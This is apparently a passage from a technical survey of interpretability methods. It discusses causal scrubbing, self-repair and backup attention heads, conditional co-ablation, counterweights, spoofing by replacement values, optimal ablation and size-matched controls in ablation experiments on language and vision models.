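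Gao and colleagues tested the circuits with mean ablation. Performance on the task was preserved when they blocked everything outside a circuit, but severely damaged when they blocked only the circuit. For three of the tasks, including list nesting, they also worked out by hand what the nodes do and checked their descriptions with activation patching.

### Looser uses of the name

Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. The other is to swap activations between inputs and check whether the resulting change matches the interpretation. The general idea of causal scrubbing seems to be more popular than the original algorithm. *Unboxing the Black Box*, for example, classifies it as a kind of ablation study in which the experimenter intervenes on the parts of a model that the hypothesis doesn't specify. This description covers only half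 the method because it omits the replacements within the important parts, which test what information each part carries.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses the principle of causal scrubbing but not its recursive algorithm. It studies transformers trained on sequences from a known random process with hidden states, and tests whether a proposed set of discrete states plays the causal role that the process predicts. The experimenters can check the answer against the known process, as in a constructed case.

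In brain research, the name "causal scrubbing" has moved further from its original meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studies a network that turns recordings from electrodes in one person's brain into speech sounds. The person spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or only imagined saying them. Maghsoudi and Mishra wanted to know which activations from spoken sentences would improve the decoding of imagined ones. They used the name for keeping one region of a layer's activations from a spoken sentence and filling the rest of the layer with activations from another, randomly chosen spoken sentence.

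The kept region was 16 of the 64 channels in the network's first stage. The decoded sound had a correlation of 0.666 with the correct sound, compared with 0.564 for a random block of the same size. In the opposite direction, from imagined to spoken, both figures were 0.575. The random control is useful, and it suggests that the chosen region carries more useful information than an average one. But the experiment has no interpretation of what the region computes, no class of inputs that should be interchangeable, and no sequence of steps to follow backwards, so it is closer to resampling ablation of everything outside one region than to causal scrubbing.

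It also gives weak support for Maghsoudi and Mishra's conclusion that the region is sufficient. Without any intervention, the network scored 0.725 on imagined speech, higher than 0.666. However, the baselines are hard to compare because replacing the whole layer with activations from spoken sentences gave 0.954, well above the network's ordinary 0.752 on spoken sentences.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

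Another line of work asks how well published circuits meet general standards, with no need for an interpretation of each step. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the model's performance. On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better, within 10 percentage points of half.
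- **Independence** tests whether the circuit contains everything relevant. Once the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the original model's.
- **Minimality** tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. Removing any edge should change the circuit's performance more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

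Two of the six circuits came from programs that researchers had compiled into transformers, so their mechanisms were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small, one for the indirect-object task and one for the "greater than" task. The other two are in small transformers, one for induction and one for predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

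| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models matched its model closely enough to pass the equivalence test, and the two from the largest model failed every test. The failures are more informative than the passes, because a pass means only that the data did not show a violation, and the study did not measure how often its first two tests miss a violation.

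The circuits are still far better than chance. The indirect-object and "greater than" circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. For all four tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model.

The independence test is a form of simultaneous blocking, since it removes a whole circuit in one run. Three of the four circuits failed it, meaning that what remained of the model still did better or worse on the same examples as the original. Some routes outside the circuit may carry the same information, or certain sentences may be harder for any part of the model, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

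Failing the minimality test is also ambiguous. The test removes one edge at a time, so two edges that carry the same information can both look unnecessary. To see how many edges each circuit could lose together, the researchers removed them cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects. The "greater than" circuit could lose about half its edges, and the indirect-object circuit about a fifth, before they reproduced the model's behaviour less closely. Each circuit can do without these edges as long as the rest remain, but some of them may still carry the same information as edges the researchers kept.

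## Joint blocking in language models

Much of the evidence that language models contain equivalent channels comes from experiments that block one part of a model and measure how the rest of the model responds. Researchers first described such a response in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

When Wang and colleagues blocked the three name mover heads in 2022, eight backup heads took over part of their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this effect in 2026. Blocking the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups, which is what they add to the logit difference without going through any later component, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

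This rise doesn't prove that the backups kept the behaviour going, so the researchers blocked the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, blocking the name movers would have lowered it by about 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the response restored about two thirds of the loss. The backups' direct contribution grew by 1.11, about twice the 0.57 lost by holding them fixed, presumably because other components adjust when the backups can't.

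Blocking the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. We would expect this positive interaction from equivalent channels. But the equivalence is only partial, because the backups already contribute something in the intact model and don't make up the whole loss when the name movers are blocked.

The result also depends on how the experimenter blocks the heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* defines blocking as setting a component's output to zero. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resampling instead, three of the four backups they examined gained almost no importance.

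### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, based on the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they blocked one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last word, using activations from 15 other prompts.

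Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which includes any response from later layers. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, since blocking a layer might also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

Later attention layers and late MLPs were responsible. In one example, blocking attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add much more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was blocked.

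The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Blocking a layer that normally adds 1 to the answer's logit therefore lowers that logit by only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show how either response can hide an important component. The network's output is z + f, where z normally copies the input u, and f is a later component that can depend on both u and z.

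- **Erasure.** If f = −z, the later component cancels whatever z adds, and the output is always 0.
- **Self-repair.** If f is 0 when z equals u and u otherwise, the later component supplies whatever is missing, and the output is always u.

Setting z to 0 leaves the output of both networks unchanged, but only the second has a backup. The large model seems to contain a mixture of the two. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the later response was tightest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, but almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs. The compensation there is therefore mostly a reduction in erasure, not another attention layer taking over.

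The experiments also don't show whether layer 20 carries the same information as layer 18. Layer 20 might only make up the lost logit, or it might also replace features that other layers use. McGrath and colleagues say it would take more detailed experiments with several blocks to tell. So their evidence supports self-repair more strongly than it supports equivalent channels.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backups because it was trained with dropout. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still encourage it. They speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would reward a model for having substitutes.

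### Later measurements of self-repair

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the search in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They blocked individual attention heads instead of whole layers and used the full range of the models' training text rather than one set of factual prompts.

Some of the self-repair came from rescaling rather than backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit difference and everything else adds 3. If blocking the head shrinks the stream by 10%, the rescaling step enlarges what remains, so the other components add 3/0.9, or about 3.33. The logit difference falls by only 0.67 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its behaviour.

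Rescaling seems to explain little of the response in later experiments. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance when the researchers held the scale fixed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in four larger models.

### Conditional co-ablation

A backup is hard to find because it does little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation therefore looks for components whose effects grow once others are missing. It requires the researcher to choose the components to remove first, called the primary set. The algorithm then has six steps:

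1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Block each remaining component alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Block the whole primary set and store the new logits.
4. Block the primary set and one remaining component together, and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Subtract that component's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every remaining component, and rank them by the result.

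A component gets a positive score only if it has more effect once the primary set is blocked. An idle component has no effect in either state, so it scores 0. A component that does an unrelated job may have a large effect, but it also scores 0 if that effect is the same in both states. A component that merely passes on information from the primary set should have less effect once that set is blocked, which gives it a negative score.

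To measure an effect, the algorithm takes the change in every token's logit and computes the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model:

size = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is its original probability, and v̄ is the weighted average change. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 2 gives a size of 1, while raising both by 2 gives a size of 0, because the probabilities stay the same. The measure doesn't require a correct answer, so researchers can use it before they know what the components do.

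The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of components. With three name movers as the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads, so the algorithm evaluates 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 conditions. With 48 prompts, this took 5.7 seconds. The run on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, took six minutes.

Like other conditional searches, the algorithm can still miss fully interchangeable backups, because when one is blocked, another takes its place. This problem doesn't arise with the backup name movers, because each seems to supply only part of what is missing.

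### How well the algorithm finds the backups

The researchers used ROC-AUC to test the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The 8 backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 such pairs.

| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
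|---|---|
| Effect of blocking each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of blocking each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Gradient-based score after blocking the name movers | 0.767 |
| Growth in effect between the two states | 0.941 |

An earlier version of *Conditional Co-Ablation* reported an improvement from 0.33 to 0.91, while the best other method reached 0.82. The comparison in the revised version starts from a stronger baseline.

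With a score of 0.941, an average of about eight other heads still rank above each backup, which matters because there are only eight backups to find. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

Comparing two states seems to matter more than exactly how each effect is measured. A gradient-based version that also compares both states scored 0.938, and the change in each head's direct contribution to the correct name scored 0.971. Wang and colleagues originally found the backups in much the same way, so these scores partly measure agreement with their earlier experiment.

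The choice of primary set also matters. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused when blocked. With each of these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC for the backups averaged 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

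To test whether the heads found by the algorithm maintain the behaviour, the researchers blocked the name movers and patched the algorithm's top eight heads with their activations from the intact run. This prevented those heads from responding to the blocking, and the logit difference fell by 0.90. Patching the eight heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were blocked lowered it by only 0.03. Patching random sets of heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though with a standard deviation of 0.37.

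The top eight heads therefore account for more of the response than the eight documented backups, for which the same test measured a drop of 0.57. Either the original list leaves out some heads that contribute to the repair, or the algorithm also picks up responses of a different kind.

Other tests gave mixed results. An incomplete circuit and the full model responded differently to the loss of the name movers, with a gap of 0.474 in logit difference. Adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.236. Adding heads ranked by their effects after the name movers were blocked reduced it more, to 0.181, even though that ranking was much worse at finding backups.

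The paper also says that blocking the name movers together with the top eight heads closely matches the effect of blocking them together with the documented backups. But the average discrepancy in the logit difference was 0.99, which is large compared with the model's normal logit difference of 2.57. With random heads in place of the top eight, the discrepancy was 1.24. The match was better for the probabilities of all tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

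The evidence beyond this circuit is positive but weaker. The algorithm's scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases involving name movers, induction and related mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The researchers also tried to complete induction circuits in eight models from six families outside GPT-2. Heads chosen by the algorithm improved the circuits more than random heads did in all eight models, but more than the next strongest induction heads did in only five. Simply choosing the next strongest induction heads therefore often works about as well.

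For GPT-2 small, the evidence still favours partly equivalent channels, because the name movers and their backups promote the same name and removing both does disproportionate damage. The wider tests show that a head's importance often changes when other heads are missing, but they don't show that these heads carry the same information.

### Counterweights that look like backups

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the blocked one. They call these components counterweights. Blocking a component also removes its counterweight's opposition, so the behaviour falls by less than expected.

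Suppose a core component adds 3 to the logit difference. In one network, a counterweight subtracts 1 whenever the core is working. In another, a backup does nothing until the core is blocked and then adds 1.

| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution while the core works | −1 | 0 |
| Contribution after the core is blocked | 0 | +1 |
| Drop from blocking the core | 2 | 2 |
| Drop from blocking the other component | −1 | 0 |
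| Drop from blocking both | 2 | 3 |
| Interaction effect | +1 | +1 |

In both networks, blocking the core reduces the output by 2 instead of 3, and the interaction effect is +1. A positive interaction can therefore occur without a backup. Holding the other component at its intact value doesn't distinguish the networks either, because it removes a compensation of 1 in both. Blocking the second component after the core does distinguish them, because it reduces the backup network's output by another 1 but has no effect on the counterweight network. Conditional co-ablation would also distinguish them, because the size of the counterweight's effect shrinks from 1 to 0, while the backup's grows.

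To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claim it made. They measured how strongly each model favoured the correct verdict by the gap between the logits of the two kinds of answer.

In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried more than half of this effect. They gradually changed the core's activation towards its value for the partner statement, rather than just blocking it. The position on this scale is the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = 0 its activation is halfway between its values for the two statements and no longer distinguishes them, and at λ = −1 it has the activation for the opposite verdict.

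At each dose, they measured the contribution of other units later in the network. Their hypothesis is that each contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. A backup that switches on only after the core fails should instead stay flat at first and then rise.

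Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a gradual response but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the others had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because the researchers selected units that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

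They also tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three are unexplained. These counts don't measure the share of the restored logit difference that comes from counterweights, so they can't be compared with the 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### How much self-repair remains

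The counterweight account is compatible with more self-repair than its name suggests, because a negative slope doesn't determine whether the unit helps. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 1.7 and a slope of −1.1. It adds 0.6 while the core works and 1.7 when the core's signal is gone. The head is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but it also acts as a backup because it supplies more of the right answer when the core fails.

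The eight backup name movers show much the same pattern as a group, with their direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68. Their response also grew steadily as the researchers blocked more of the name movers. The straight-line account can describe this kind of response, but the backup name movers are still helping more, not merely opposing the correct answer less. The account is most convincing for units that oppose the correct answer in the intact model, such as the late MLPs in the Hydra study.

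Ahmad and colleagues have stronger evidence for their claim that the ability to compensate exists before any blocking. They could partly predict the strength of a unit's response from the model's weights. Their measure of how well the core's output aligns with what the unit reads had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope. However, the measure predicted the unit's normal effect about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

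Their experiment also includes a case of simultaneous blocking, in three models that each have two core neurons. Changing both neurons moved the later units more than changing either one alone, and at low doses the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate ones. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the part of the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is changed. The core neurons therefore look partly equivalent to each other, while most of the units that respond to them compete with them.

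### Two groups of heads in Pythia 1B

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, blocked groups of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In Pythia 1B, one group had the attention pattern of name movers, and another had the pattern of the heads that steer name movers away from the repeated name. Xu replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured how often the model's top answer to the indirect-object task was right.

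| Heads blocked | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0 |
| Name-mover pattern | About 97% | +7 |
| Steering pattern | About 57% | −33 |
| Both groups | 37.6% | −53 |

The separate changes add up to a loss of 26 points, but blocking both groups together caused a loss of 53, so the interaction effect is about +27 points. The joint block also changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one, which testing each group alone would not have predicted.

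Xu interprets the result as evidence for a redundant late route alongside an early one. The early route involves heads that attend to the previous token, and blocking those heads alone lowered accuracy by 82 points. If either route were enough, blocking the early one should have lowered accuracy only slightly. The model more likely needs both, perhaps because the later heads use the early heads' output.

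The two late groups of heads may partly compensate for each other, but effects that add in logits can still interact in accuracy. Blocking them jointly shows that these heads matter together, but not that they are equivalent.

Xu also found that the same procedure selects different heads in different models. The group whose removal hurt performance on this task most was the previous-token group in Pythia 1B, the steering group in OLMo 1B and the name-mover group in OLMoE. A backup relationship in one model is therefore weak evidence for the same relationship in another. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, which conflicts with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

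### Option names and descriptions

A network can also receive information through two channels that disagree. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. The model places a marker token before each option and computes the option's score at that marker.

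To test whether a model chooses by name or by description, Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description. The description of the right option stayed the same, so a model that uses descriptions should still choose correctly. Their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name on 58.8% of 951 questions and chose the right description on 33.1%. A second version, fine-tuned on examples that included shuffled or meaningless names, followed the misplaced name on only 10.9%.

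They then blocked attention edges from the markers by cutting them in every head of layers 14 to 17 (of 28) at once. When they blocked the edges from each marker to its option's name, the fine-tuned model followed the name on 16.2% of a sample of 320 questions, down from 66.9%. With the original names, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 90.0% compared with 90.3%.

Khan and colleagues had used two kinds of question to choose the layers. On two other kinds, blocking the name edges reduced the rate at which the model followed the name from 75.0% to 19.4%. Blocking the edges to the descriptions made the model follow the name more often. As controls, they blocked the edges from the markers to the question, to the other options and to the text, none of which changed the rate. The effect therefore depends on which edges are blocked, not just on disturbing attention in those layers.

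This is strong evidence that names and descriptions compete when they disagree. The models trained on shuffled names also support this. They rarely followed misplaced names, but blocking their description edges raised the rate to 56–58%. Training had left the name channel in place and made the description channel strong enough to outweigh it.

On ordinary questions, however, the two channels are close to equivalent, because either is nearly enough on its own. Removing all the descriptions lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.8%, and replacing the names with letters lowered it to 85.3%. If both were missing, the model would have no way to tell the options apart and could only guess, so the joint drop would be far larger than the sum of the two separate drops. Whether two channels are equivalent or competing can thus depend on the inputs, even within the same network.

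Blocking heads one at a time would have missed most of this. The largest effect from any single head was 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. The amount of attention from markers to names predicted which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not which individual heads did (correlation 0.01).

Activation patching gave similar results across layers. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' activations from a run with the original names into a run with the misplaced names. From layer 16 onwards, this undid the effect of moving the names. Copying the activations of the description, question or text tokens did not undo any of the effect.

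The location surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the model would read names in the first third of the network. Of the predictions they wrote down in advance, 12 could be scored, and nine of those were wrong. The questions are synthetic and all the models share one architecture, so it isn't clear how far the findings apply to other models.

### Heads that follow sentence structure

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, looked for overlapping channels in how models process grammar. In "He sat on the chair", a standard grammatical analysis links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some attention heads follow the single link between "sat" and "chair", while others directly connect "sat" and "on", which are two links apart.

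In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the researchers selected the 10% that best matched the single link and the 10% that best matched the two-link path. They flattened the attention of each set. A flattened head keeps its normal weight on the first token, which often receives heavy attention regardless of its meaning, and spreads the rest evenly over the other available tokens. The head no longer weights some of these other tokens more than others, but it still passes on an average of their content.

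They measured the damage on two tests. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context. BLiMP tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

| Heads flattened | Drop on LAMBADA, in points | Drop on BLiMP, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single-link set | 4.70 | 1.35 |
| Two-link set | 25.17 | 4.81 |
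| Both sets | 32.99 | 7.11 |

The last row uses the full union of the two sets, which overlap, so it contains more than 120 heads but fewer than 240. Sashida and colleagues don't give the exact number. Blocking any of the three sets did more damage than blocking random heads, and the random control for the union had as many heads as the union itself.

On LAMBADA, the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 3.12 points. This is not the interaction effect, because the sum counts the shared heads twice. If D is the single-link set and M is the two-link set, the correct formula is

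I = E(D and M) − E(D) − E(M) + E(shared heads)

We can't calculate the interaction without testing the shared heads separately. If blocking them alone lowered accuracy by 3 points, for example, the interaction would be about +6 points. The interaction is positive if blocking them doesn't improve accuracy, but that would be weak evidence for equivalent channels, because accuracy may fall faster as more heads lose their normal attention, whether or not those heads do the same job.

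The large drop from the two-link set alone is also evidence against full equivalence. If the single-link heads could do the same work, the model should have lost much less than 25 points while they were still available. Sashida and colleagues conclude that models can use both kinds of route, which fits the data. The results offer little support for redundancy beyond the small surplus, and largely additive contributions from partly overlapping sets would explain them about as well. A better test would compare the union with an equally large set of heads chosen only for the two-link path, and also flatten the shared heads on their own.

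## Effects produced by the replacement value

Every blocking experiment removes the information a channel carried and replaces it with another value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the effects of these two changes deletion and spoofing, respectively. Only deletion shows how much the network needed the channel. Spoofing can make the network treat the current input as a different one, and it can conflict with what the other channels carry, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

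Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", the right answer, and nothing to the logit of "John". Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit difference by 3. Replacing it with the output from a sentence where "John" is the right answer lowers the difference by 6. Half of that drop comes from losing the 3 added to "Mary", and the other half is spoofing, because the replacement adds 3 to "John".

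### Why joint blocks carry more risk

Each replacement shifts the residual stream. Six equal shifts in the same direction add up to six times the size of one. If their directions are unrelated, the total is about √6, or 2.4, times the size of one. A network may tolerate a small shift but not a large one. Suppose it works normally until the shift exceeds 2 units, and blocking either of two channels causes a shift of 1.5 units in the same direction. Blocking one channel has no effect, but blocking both causes a shift of 3 units and breaks the behaviour. The interaction effect is positive, as it would be for equivalent channels, even if neither channel carried useful information.

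Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that replacements at different depths also compound through the non-linear layers they share. In GPT-2 small, the heads outside the indirect-object circuit push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is blocked. Blocking only the circuit's 26 heads therefore lowered the logit difference by more than 4.7, while blocking all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Lost information can't explain the larger drop from blocking fewer heads, because blocking all 144 removes at least as much information.

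### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Redwood Research prefers resampling to both zero and mean ablation, for three reasons:

- **Unnatural states.** Zero and mean ablation can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. If a component always outputs +1 or −1, its mean is 0, which never occurs. A resampled activation is always one that the component really produces.
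- **Unpredictable effects.** Training doesn't constrain what the network does in such states. In Redwood's example, a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when an unimportant module is at its mean. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the model tends to guess too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low.
- **Lost variation.** A constant removes variation that the network may depend on, as in the dropout example, where a module looks useless because zeroing it brings in its backup.

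Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to test circuits in their weight-sparse models. They accept that resampling from the full training text is a stricter test, and their circuits did much worse on it in early experiments, but they argue that mean ablation is only slightly less rigorous. They also tried activation patching, which made good scores easier to get but produced less complete circuits, probably because patching misses components whose activations are the same in both prompts.

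Resampling adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. Kousar and Zia (2026) point out in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that it also makes a larger change than mean ablation. If an activation has variance σ², replacing it with its mean moves it by an average squared distance of σ². Replacing it with an independent sample moves it by 2σ², because both values vary, so the typical shift is about 1.4 (√2) times as large. In one image classifier, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in 7 of 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

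### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the network's ordinary output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. The experimenter finds the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

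This constant, a*, does the least average damage of any single value. It also does no more average damage than any other replacement that is independent of the current input. A method such as resampling uses many values, and its expected damage is the average of the damage from each, which can't be lower than the damage from a*. These methods all delete everything the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

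Li and Janson tested the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They also compared each method with a paired replacement, which uses the value from the same sentence with unrelated names swapped in.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with the paired replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
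| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Paired sentence | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, more than four fifths of the damage from resampling was therefore spoofing. Mean ablation came closer to the best constant, which counts against Redwood's preference for resampling if the aim is to measure how much a component's information matters. The paired sentence came closest, but it preserves some information about the input, and researchers can't easily construct suitable pairs for many behaviours.

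Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a component, which isn't always what a researcher wants to know. In the dormant-backup network, the best constant for A is 0, because setting A to 0 triggers the backup. Optimal ablation therefore gives A no importance, although every ordinary output depends on A. Redwood's argument about lost variation applies to the best constant as much as to the mean.

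The method also takes a lot of computation when several components are blocked at once. The best value for one component depends on which others are blocked, so the experimenter has to repeat the search for every set. Li and Janson consider this impractical for ACDC, which tests a new set at every edge.

### An audit of single-head ablation

An ablation can target the wrong activations, whatever replacement value it uses. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't remove single heads. The model places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the mixed output.

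For example, suppose two heads output a and b, and the matrix turns these into a + b and a − b. Setting a to 0 before the mixing removes the first head and gives b and −b. Setting the first number to 0 after the mixing gives 0 and a − b, which still depends on both heads' outputs.

Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. The head effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap.

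Measuring effects by accuracy would have caused another problem. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but none of the sums in an arithmetic task used for comparison. No intervention can lower an accuracy of zero, so every head would have looked irrelevant to arithmetic. On the copying task, accuracy could have hidden large losses of confidence. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change on both tasks.

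With the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them again on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which means the probability fell by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had an average as high as 0.412.

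The evidence that these heads specialise in copying was weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 and that share rose to 27.4%. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which would fit a more general role.

Huang removed each head separately and averaged the effects for the chosen five and for the controls. That is enough for claims about single heads, but blocking heads jointly would require a separate run for each random set, because the effects of removing single heads don't show how heads interact. Huang acknowledges that zero is an unnatural replacement value and that the audit used no other.

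### Controls of equal size

Random heads are an imperfect control because replacing one head may shift the residual stream much more than replacing another. Kousar and Zia designed a control that produces exactly the same shift. They mainly studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, another kind of sequence-processing component. They tested it on 50,000 images.

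Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the vector Δ = mean − x to the residual stream. The first control added the same numbers at the same place but shuffled their order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), a shuffled version is (0, 3, −1). This keeps the vector's length but makes its direction unrelated to what the block computed. A second control kept each number in place and flipped signs at random, giving for example (−3, −1, 0). If the real replacement does more damage than these controls, the difference reflects the content removed from the block's output.

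In the smallest MambaVision model, most of the apparent importance of single blocks disappeared when their removal was compared with shuffled controls. Removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while its shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. Only one of the 12 removals lowered accuracy significantly more than its control. The ranking of blocks mostly reflected where the network is sensitive to any disturbance.

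This isn't true of every network. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real and shuffled replacements differed significantly in 7 of 12 layers, but in two of those the shuffled replacement did more damage. In the first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real replacement a drop of 1.4, so a control can itself be unusually harmful. MambaVision's blocks also do little damage, which leaves little room for a large difference between replacements. Relative to the damage, the content effects in the smallest model were about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

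For joint blocks, Kousar and Zia used two versions of the shuffled control. One shuffled each block differently. The other used the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage of the network, so that shifts that normally point the same way still did. Their figures for removing all six attention blocks give these interaction effects, in percentage points:

| Replacement | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
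|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.0 | 20.6 | +17.6 |
| Same shuffle within each stage | 3.1 | 7.8 | +4.7 |
| Different shuffle in each block | 3.1 | 4.2 | +1.1 |

About a quarter of the interaction appears even when the replacements are unrelated to what the blocks computed. The rest is good evidence that the blocks together carry something important, though not necessarily the same information.

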